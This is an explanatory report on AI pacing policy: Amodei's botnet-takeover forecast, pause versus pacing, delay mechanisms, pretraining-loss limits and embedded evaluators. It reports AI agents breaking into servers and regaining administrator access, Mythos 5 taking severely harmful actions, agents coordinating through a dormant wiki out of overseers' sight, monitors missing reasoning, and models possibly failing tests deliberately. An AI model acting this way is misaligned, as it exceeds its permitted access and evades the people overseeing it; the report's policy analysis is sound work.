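A botnet is a network of computers or other devices that an attacker has infected and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Criminals use botnets to flood websites with traffic, commit advertising fraud or spread more malicious software. A persistent botnet survives attempts to remove it.

The takeover that Amodei fears within 6 to 12 months would use such a botnet. He writes of "the entire internet" and of damage that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, a sum he mentions in a parenthesis without showing how he reached it. The forecast depends on several assumptions:

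- **Capability.** Agents that reached 41 servers at one company would have to take over devices of every kind, all over the world. TechSpot's *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* describes a botnet of more than 10 million Android TV devices that Google dismantled. It was about 240,000 times the size of the July intrusion, counted in machines, and still only a small part of the internet.
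- **Staying power.** The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded when many of them stopped. A lasting botnet would need either malicious software that works without the agents, or copies of the model on machines that its developer cannot switch off.
- **Weak defences.** The company running the agents would have to miss the attack for long enough, and so would a great many victims.
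- **Motive.** The agents would have to see a botnet as useful. This is easier to imagine than it sounds, since 66 of METR's 100 recruits were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials.
- **Unchanged misalignment.** Stronger models would have to be about as willing to do harm as the July agents were.

Some evidence counts against the last assumption. In one of Anthropic's simulated replications, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far this result applies to the real world. Even if it does apply, 30% is not very reassuring when a company runs thousands of agents at once, because a swarm can do serious harm without all of them taking part. The problem at OpenAI also wasn't confined to one model. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model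 from the same family as Astra found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

Defences have improved too. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or reinforcement learning. It also found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But Anthropic reports that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

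Some researchers share Amodei's sense of urgency. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, writing that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Criminals could then launch a swarm on purpose, so the danger would no longer depend on misalignment.

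Criminals already use AI to run botnets. Trend Micro describes a man who used it to move a live botnet to new control servers in six minutes, doing only 11% of the work himself. *The Industrialization of Botnets*, by Verma, Patel and Dulude, found that botnets now exploit newly published flaws within hours, often before owners can fix their devices. AI can already do some of the work of running a botnet, but that is still a long way from controlling the internet.

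Others were calmer, although they wrote before Amodei's forecast. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argued in July that the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than attackers, and that long-established security basics still determine the outcome. He has a point, since the agents relied partly on credentials left in public view. But they also found previously unknown flaws, and basic precautions can only limit the damage from those.

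The AI sceptic Gary Marcus had played down the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which he called only "incrementally better" than earlier models. BBC Science Focus's *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse* reports that he cited an analysis by the security company Aisle, in which small, cheap models could do much of the same work. If that is right, Mythos Preview was a smaller advance than it seemed, but the ability to carry out cyberattacks is also more widespread.

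The incident is good evidence that a swarm of capable agents can take serious unauthorised actions when nobody is watching closely. It is much weaker evidence that agents could take over the whole internet, which would require a vastly larger scale and a way to survive being switched off.

Amodei's window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027, so as of early December 2026 it has not opened. Capabilities are still improving quickly, while the companies say their newer models are better aligned. Even if nothing happens in 2027, that would not prove him wrong, because he said only that a swarm "could be capable" of this. More useful signs would be agents that break into many unrelated organisations at once, or that keep control of other people's machines after their developer has shut them down. The July agents reached only a few outside targets, and Hugging Face removed them within three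 days.

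## How pacing differs from a pause

Amodei wants AI companies to keep building stronger models, but more slowly. In the September essay, he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Even then, he expected progress would "still seem fast".

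News reports were often less precise. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described a call for companies to slow their rollout of powerful tools. But rollout is only the last stage, and a company could withhold one model from customers while improving the next as fast as ever. CNA's June headline, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), had gone further. According to the article's more careful summary, Anthropic had said that a real pause would require major companies in several countries to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks the September call protects the companies that made it, but accurately sums up its content as "Not stop. Not pause training."

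The word "pause" is ambiguous because a company can pause one stage of its work without pausing development. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models in November, as Eadicicco (2026) correctly reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but its research continued. A pause on development is a much bigger step, in which companies stop making more capable models for a set time or until they meet some condition.

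### What each would change

A narrow pause, like the one proposed in 2023, bans only the training of models above a certain level. A broad pause, which Lifland wants, also covers the research that leads to such models. The table compares both with the rules that Amodei proposed in September and November 2026.

| Stage | A pause | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Research on new methods | A broad pause forbids work meant to raise capabilities. A narrow one leaves it alone. | Leaves it alone, except that the newest models may not help with it at first |
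| Pretraining | Forbids it for any model above the limit | Delays it until the company has assessed the risks. The government could block it. |
| Later training | Forbids it where it would take a model above the limit. Safety training can continue. | Leaves it alone, but outside evaluators examine how the company does it |
| Testing | Leaves it alone | Requires more of it, by government agencies or licensed outsiders |
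| Use inside the company | Leaves existing models alone | Delays it until the company has assessed the risks, and delays use in AI research for longer |
| Release to customers | Leaves existing models on sale | Delays it until the model has gone through testing. The government could block it. |

In practice, pacing and a pause differ most in how they treat research. Under pacing, a lab waiting to start pretraining can use the time to find better training methods, which may let it recover part of the delay once the run begins. A narrow pause that covers only large training runs has the same weakness. A broad pause that also covers research avoids it but is harder to enforce, because a large training run occupies many chips for months, while a promising experiment may need only a few.

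A pause only on new pretraining runs would also be less effective now than in 2023, because companies get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning after pretraining. During such a pause, they could keep making existing models considerably more capable.

### The 2023 letter

The best-known call for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the labs did not quickly agree. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

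No major lab announced a pause and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, so this hardly counts as agreement. Musk announced a new AI company in July, well within the six months. The letter probably helped make AI risk a mainstream political subject. Later that year the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading labs, and Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed, since the popularity of ChatGPT was pushing governments in the same direction.

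The request was narrower than its reputation suggests. The signatories wrote that they did not want a pause on AI development in general, and they encouraged labs to keep making existing systems safer and more reliable. Amodei has asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. The signatories proposed that labs and independent experts use it to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. This is fairly similar to his own 2026 plan. His stronger point is that the models of 2023 showed few of the failures that such protocols would have to prevent.

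The six-month period was also arbitrary, with no guarantee that any problem would be solved by the end. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, instead proposed pausing in response to test results. A developer that found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model would pause certain work and notify its competitors, who would pause related work of their own. They would all resume once they had adequate safety measures.

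Amodei's November proposal would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If the safety work goes well, such a rule delays companies briefly. But if nobody can work out how to make the next model safe, the rule stops them until someone does, and pacing becomes a pause. How much the two policies differ therefore depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be.

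### Amodei's case against stopping

In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Anthropic had argued that a pause by a single lab would only "change who the front-runner is" and would not create the wider public deliberation that is missing.

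These arguments apply to different proposals. The danger of losing to a rival is a good reason not to pause alone, but little reason to reject a pause that rivals join. The benefits of AI count against any delay, including the one Amodei wants. If people can build AI safely given enough care, that is a reason to give them time, whether through pacing or a pause.

On 6 December, Amodei conceded much of this. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, but that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", "then yes, we should do it." He thought the chances of such a pause were very low, especially of keeping it in place for long.

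A global pause would delay the benefits of AI at least as much as a national one. So less than a week after calling a pause undesirable, Amodei was willing to accept that delay if everyone else stopped too. His main objection seems to be that others won't stop. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) also reports his view that a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two, about as much time as he had hoped in September to gain from pacing.

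### Pausing first

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would reverse the order. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while looking for other ways to slow China down.

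Their case depends on the judgement that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If they are right, racing ahead only brings the dangerous models closer, and the United States will eventually need an agreement because it can't gain enough time by itself.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also address the worry that China would catch up in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). They point out that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, and may steal models and algorithms outright. If American companies advanced more slowly, there would be less to copy or steal. This would reduce the risk of China catching up but not remove it, because Chinese labs also do their own research.

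The plan looks weakest during the negotiations. The United States would use up more of its lead each month, so a Chinese government that wanted to catch up would have a reason to keep talking and never sign. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly considers a pause a likely blunder because a country that halts progress may have to resume it later from a worse position. Lifland's fallback limits the damage only if American officials can tell in time that the talks won't produce an agreement.

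Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how dangerous the next few years look. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and doubts that a year or two will be enough, could reasonably give up part of the lead for a chance at a treaty. People who think alignment is mostly careful engineering will see much less reason to. The practical disagreement with Amodei is smaller than it sounds from the slogans, because Lifland, who would pause now, would fall back on a slow pace if diplomacy failed, and Amodei would slow down now but accept a pause if it succeeded.

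### Against slowing at all

President Trump rejects both options. He argues that restrictions would give China an edge, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). This is a strong objection to a long slowdown in one country, but a weaker one to a short slowdown by the country that is ahead. It also assumes that whoever builds the most capable AI will be able to control it.

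Amodei himself makes a better argument against slowing down. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. If he is right about the cures, a great many people could die for each year of delay. Pacing should lead to fewer of these deaths than a pause of the same length, because scientists would still get better models, only later. There would be fewer still if new treatments mostly have to wait for clinical trials and regulators, which neither pacing nor a pause would slow down.

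In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) is similarly enthusiastic about AI but argues that pacing would speed up its useful adoption. His motto, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying about not rushing.

This argument has some merit. A hospital or bank that builds a system around one model has to retest the system when it switches to the next, so it may prefer to wait if a much better model arrives every few months. A serious accident could also frighten customers or lead to harsh laws. Engineers at Anthropic already produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so stronger models will not necessarily help them finish more work.

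But no customer has to adopt every new model, and a company that needs abilities today's models lack would gain nothing from a slower frontier. So Rao's argument works best for jobs that current models can already do, where organisations mainly need time to rearrange their work. The argument is also about the economy, so a government might accept it and still want a pause, or reject it and still want pacing for safety reasons.

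### A slowdown without a number

The most damaging objection to pacing is that nobody knows how much slowing it requires. If a company promises to stop training, outsiders can at least ask whether it has stopped, but a promise to go more slowly needs a speed to compare against. Leicht, who is sympathetic to the idea, writes that "no one knows what that means" or how to put it into practice. He takes pacing to mean choosing the speed of AI development, which would include going faster when security and resilience are good enough. By that definition, a company could be pacing without slowing down.

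The three steps in Amodei's September plan include no maximum rate of improvement, no way to measure the rate and no earlier period to compare it with. He asked for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" without proposing any. He wanted companies to take "adequate" time, but did not say who would decide what was adequate. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complains that the proposals "fall apart in the details". His example is the comparison between outside evaluators and banking supervisors, who are backed by the threat of serious government penalties.

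METR's figures show how much the missing baseline matters. Anthropic's recent pace is about 1.9 times that of the period before October 2025. If Anthropic cut its pace by a quarter, it could truthfully say it had slowed down, but its models would still be improving about 40% faster than in the earlier period. Outsiders might not notice the cut, because the 1.9 figure is so uncertain.

Amodei was more specific in his November essay. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days, at least initially, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. They would also have to assess risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. He wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

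The rule about capability levels, which he presented as pacing proper, stayed vague. He wrote of "certain capability thresholds" and "corresponding improvements in safety and security" without saying where the thresholds are or how much improvement is enough. Experts would disagree about both. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate", so he might want to hold back a model that Anthropic thought ready. Lifland expects such judgements to be contested whatever the law says, because the science of risk assessment is still so poor. He would still prefer the government to make them, since he does not trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

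Exact dates can be hard to interpret too. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and Amodei called this a very substantial delay in such a close race. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose such a trick. That is plausible, but readers can't tell from the announcement alone, whereas an evaluator who had seen the company's original training schedule could.

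Amodei's version of pacing is vague, but others have made the idea more specific. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. A regulator could watch for AIs reaching that level, but measuring the delay would still require guessing when they would otherwise have reached it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that a company spends on making its models more capable. It suggests a cap of 15%, which it roughly estimates would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. An auditor could check whether a company had kept to the cap, but the length of the delay would be much harder to check, because researchers might find ways to make faster progress with less computing power.

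## Ways to slow development and how much each would delay

By December 2026, Amodei and his critics were arguing about four ways a company could slow down. It could start a pretraining run late, keep a new model out of AI research for a while, cap the computing power it spends on research, or hold back any model that passes a certain level of capability until its safeguards match that level. The AI Futures Project's estimates of the time gained range from two or three days to about a year, depending on the method.

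### Anthropic's voluntary delays

In his November essay, Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking by itself, before any law required them:

- Anthropic put off pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time mainly to guard the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.
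- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work may continue during the wait, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Amodei called the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.
- Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. These are filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.
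- Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that they include several of the most senior capability leads.

Anthropic's six-week hold delays the start of pretraining for a model. A separate hold on release covers models further along and has no fixed end. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

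Anthropic is continuing much of its work during its pretraining delay. In a footnote reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Amodei wrote that smaller-scale research has not stopped and will let Anthropic "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published charts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic therefore began the delay with a considerably better model than the public has seen.

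The staff transfers could slow capability research more than the postponed run does, because they affect every project those people would have worked on. The size of the slowdown depends on how many capability researchers remain and how long the others stay away.

### Starting a pretraining run late

A company delays a training run when it has the design, data and chips ready but waits to start until a set date or until it meets some condition. An auditor with access to the company's clusters could see whether a run of the planned size had begun.

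Postponing a training run can delay the model by less than the length of the pause, because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. For example, if a run would take twelve weeks with November's methods, and six more weeks of research cut that to ten, the model arrives four weeks late instead of six.

In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

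Amodei is thinking of Anthropic's place in a close race when he calls the same six weeks "very substantial", whereas Lifland estimates how much later the danger arrives. A delay can set back the company that accepts it and still benefit everyone else very little.

### Waiting before a new model does research

A waiting period acts directly on recursive self-improvement. For a set time after a company finishes training a model, researchers who want to make the next model more capable can use only older models to write code and design experiments. They can still study the new model, and under Anthropic's version they can use it for safety work. Amodei wants a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first.

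The time gained depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. Let *W* be the number of days it would take to develop the next generation with the old model's help, and suppose the new model makes research *r* times faster. If researchers may use the new model at once, the work takes

*W*/*r* days.

If they must wait *d* days, they do *d* days' worth of work at the old speed and the remaining *W* − *d* at the new speed. The total is

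*d* + (*W* − *d*)/*r* days.

Subtracting one from the other gives the delay to that generation:

*d* − *d*/*r* = *d*(1 − 1/*r*).

With *r* = 1.5, a third of the wait becomes delay. A 90-day wait adds 30 days of delay per generation, a 60-day wait adds 20, and Anthropic's 14-day wait adds just under 5. The rest of the wait adds no delay because researchers keep working at the old speed.

The formula holds only while *d* is shorter than a generation, which here lasts *W*. If the wait were longer, researchers would finish the next model before they were allowed to use the current one, and the delay to that generation could not exceed *W*(1 − 1/*r*).

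An *r* of 1.5 is probably too high for a single generation today. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that research engineering was about 1.4 times faster with AI than without it at the start of 2026, and later about 1.6 times faster at OpenAI and Anthropic. Going from 1.4 to 1.6 is a speedup of only about 1.14 times, and part of that came from better tools and from people learning to use them. At *r* = 1.14, a 90-day wait would delay development by about 11 days and a 14-day wait by less than two.

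The delay grows if models take over more of the research. At *r* = 3, a 90-day wait delays development by 60 days. This is attractive because the wait has little effect while AI helps only modestly, and a large effect once self-improvement becomes fast.

Companies could get round the rule in several ways. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could improve a model in many small steps and argue that none was significant. It could also describe capability research as safety research, since the two often use the same methods.

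To check compliance, an auditor would need complete records of which models the researchers used, and would compare them with the date training ended. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any such rule on computers that nobody effectively monitors. So even a rule that counts days requires an auditor to know what the company's chips are doing.

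### Capping research compute

Larsen and Dean would start by collecting that information. Each company would regularly disclose how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. They would then cap the share that goes to capability research.

| Use of computing power | Example company today | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
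| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the disclosure, the company also states how much of its customers' usage it trains on. Otherwise, it could gather training data and report that activity as customer service.

A cap is easier on a company's finances than a halt, because chips that can't be used for research can still earn money from customers. Its success depends on how experiments are categorized, and some improve both safety and capabilities. Under a 15% cap, a company that doubles its total computing power can also double the amount it uses for research. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a stricter cap that would hold research at 10% of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026, or even at zero.

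Safety research could also get its extra computing power from what is now used to serve customers, rather than from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources in an economic model. In the model, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. This doesn't delay new capabilities. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

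The strength of this argument against any slowdown depends on how Gan set up the model. The model's regulator can delay a capability only up to a fixed limit, so the model can't show what a long slowdown would achieve. Gan also assumed the starting risks of 75% and 25%. Still, the result suggests that labs could do much more safety work without waiting for an agreement on pacing.

### Blocking models at capability thresholds

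Amodei is open to compute caps, but Johnson reports that he is more "enthusiastic" about capability thresholds. A regulator would name an ability that is dangerous without safeguards, such as breaking into well-defended networks. Companies or outside testers would check each new model for it. If a model had the ability and the company lacked safeguards for it, training or deployment would stop until the safeguards were ready.

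AI companies already include part of this in their published safety policies. METR (2025) looked for common elements in those policies, including thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk and commitments to stop deploying a model if it reaches a threshold before protections are in place. Amodei would extend the principle to training and have the government enforce it.

Checking a threshold means showing that a model is still below it, which is getting harder. Developers used to do this by citing difficult tests their models failed. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how that evidence was disappearing by early 2026, when models were approaching the top of even METR's suite of long tasks. Once a model passes every available test, the results no longer show what it can't do. A model that recognises a test might also fail it deliberately.

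### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project measures the effect of a waiting period on two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, which would let a company fully automate its AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Method | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
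| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to the Superhuman AI Researcher, about 4 weeks to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to the Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| A 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | About a year to the explosive acceleration of AI progress |
| Capability thresholds | No estimate, since the delay depends on how quickly safeguards improve |

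The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait stays in force throughout "takeoff", when AI takes over AI research and capabilities rise very quickly. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The figures for both waits are medians of wide distributions, and Larsen and Dean call their figure for the cap a rough estimate. The rows also use different milestones, so exact ratios between them would be misleading.

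The simple formula gives similar answers. At *r* = 1.5, a 14-day wait delays each generation by a little under five days, so three generations would add up to the two weeks in the table. The delay to the later milestone is longer, probably because more generations come before it and each new model by then speeds up research more.

These estimates come from a group that designed the compute cap and wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei does, so its figure for the cap deserves particular caution. The ranking is still believable, because postponing a pretraining run delays one step once, while a waiting period or a cap slows the research behind every later model.

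In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. By these figures, his 60- to 90-day wait would add two to five months, and only the compute cap, which he likes less, would add a year. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to adopt a more durable policy.

Some of the time gained could also be lost later. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that nearly every way of slowing AI builds up an "overhang", a stock of unused progress. A company that can't start large training runs still accumulates better training methods. A waiting period leaves it with stronger models than its researchers are allowed to use, and a compute cap leaves it with chips it can move back to research. When the restriction ends, progress may jump.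 They still think a delay is worthwhile unless the jump does more harm than the extra time did good, and a regulator could soften the jump by lifting the limit gradually.

### Measuring the pace

The simplest thing to regulate is the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. In June, Amodei proposed using this measure to decide which models needed testing. But Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer. A rule that covered only models above that level would have missed them.

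backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, sees bad news here for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs so little computing power, somebody could train a dangerous one on a cluster too small for anyone to watch. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

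A cap on research computing is less vulnerable to this problem than a limit on individual training runs, because labs need a lot of computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed measuring the models themselves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. A model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If it gave probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its loss over *N* tokens is

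*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>).

Perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, where *L* is the loss, and lower is better. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

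He also published OpenAI's figures, which show a sharp acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. At the new rate, loss falls as much in six weeks as it previously did in about ten months. Anyone proposing to slow AI to its "normal" speed therefore has to specify which rate they mean.

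Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but he thinks loss alone would make a poor limit, because it does not register what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these examples from his article, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
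| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable by 12 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that a limit on pretraining also gives labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a shared limit than they are. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could solve much of this with a common set of test data, but they worry about cheating. For example, a company could train a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model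 would give the first Z in the test data a probability of zero, which would make its loss infinite and the model appear incapable. Auditors would catch this, but they might miss a subtler trick.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even an honest measure of AI capability lacks equal units, so a ten-point gain may be a small improvement at one point on an index and a huge one at another. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of a recent acceleration in three of four metrics, so whether progress appears to have accelerated also depends partly on the choice of metric.

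Lewis's objection rules out a literal speed limit, such as "half as fast as in 2026", because nobody can say what half as fast means. It applies much less to the methods above. A threshold only requires people to agree on when a model has passed a certain point, and waiting periods and caps are measured in days and chips.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He wants Anthropic to share data on them with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how computing power is divided and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. Several measures are harder to game than one, but someone still has to decide what to do when they conflict.

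### Compute caps or safety thresholds

Amodei prefers thresholds because they let a company carry on if it makes its model safe, which gives every lab a commercial reason to build safer technology. A compute cap provides no such incentive because it limits careful and careless companies equally.

Westover thinks this incentive would fail in practice. Westover criticises a version in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it can't. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous models would probably go ahead with official approval. Regulators could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

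The other main objection to thresholds is timing. Westover compares relying on them to driving towards a cliff with a plan to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down sooner, in case the brakes are weaker than expected. A lab that comes close to building a dangerous model also has methods worth stealing, even if it never deploys the model. A promise to stop later is also less likely to persuade a rival than slowing down now.

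Amodei's version avoids part of this problem because it would block training as well as deployment, so it could stop a company before the dangerous model exists. The objection about evidence still applies in full, because to block a training run, a regulator would have to judge a model that nobody has built yet, which is harder than judging a finished one.

Leicht is right that every proposed mechanism has flaws, but those of thresholds are more serious at the moment. Auditors can already count chips to enforce a cap, while thresholds depend on a science of risk assessment that hardly exists. The cap is therefore the better tool for the next year or so, provided that progress continues to depend on large amounts of computing power. However, the cap has no condition for ending, and regulators would need some test of safety to decide when to raise it from 15% to 30%. Westover's own plan has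 researchers develop the science of risk assessment while the restrictions are in force. If they succeeded, thresholds like Amodei's could replace the cap.

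## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Checking a compute cap or a waiting period requires seeing what a company does with its chips and its newest models. Competitors can't see this, and the public knows little beyond what the company publishes. The first step of Amodei's September plan is to give a team of outsiders continuing access, close to an employee's, to the work of every frontier AI company. Anthropic adopted this step at once, and Altman promised to match it.

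These embedded evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, which is the largest change from earlier practice. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model and could see its written reasoning. METR also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one staff member. This access was enough for METR to form a preliminary view of how well the model could do AI research. METR could not have learned from it whether something had gone wrong in training months earlier, or whether a manager had overruled a warning.

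An embedded evaluator might be able to tell whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes outsiders who observe models during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to employees. Suppose a company has promised not to use a new model in capability research for 60 days. Nobody can tell from the finished product which model wrote its training code, but somebody with access to the internal logs can check, and can ask the researchers if the logs look odd. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the "key step" for verifying any promise to slow down. A rival deciding whether to slow down too would also have more reason to trust an outsider's word than Anthropic's.

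Amodei admits that a company's own reports can't do this job. Anthropic's model cards (the documents it publishes with each new model) and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei writes, in a line that Ball picked out, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball gives the example of OpenAI, which did not disclose that its agents had used a dormant German wiki to coordinate with one another. The public learned of this only when independent researchers found it. In Ball's view, a company's account of its own incidents is incomplete even if nobody lies, because an employee decides how much to include.

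### The arrangements so far

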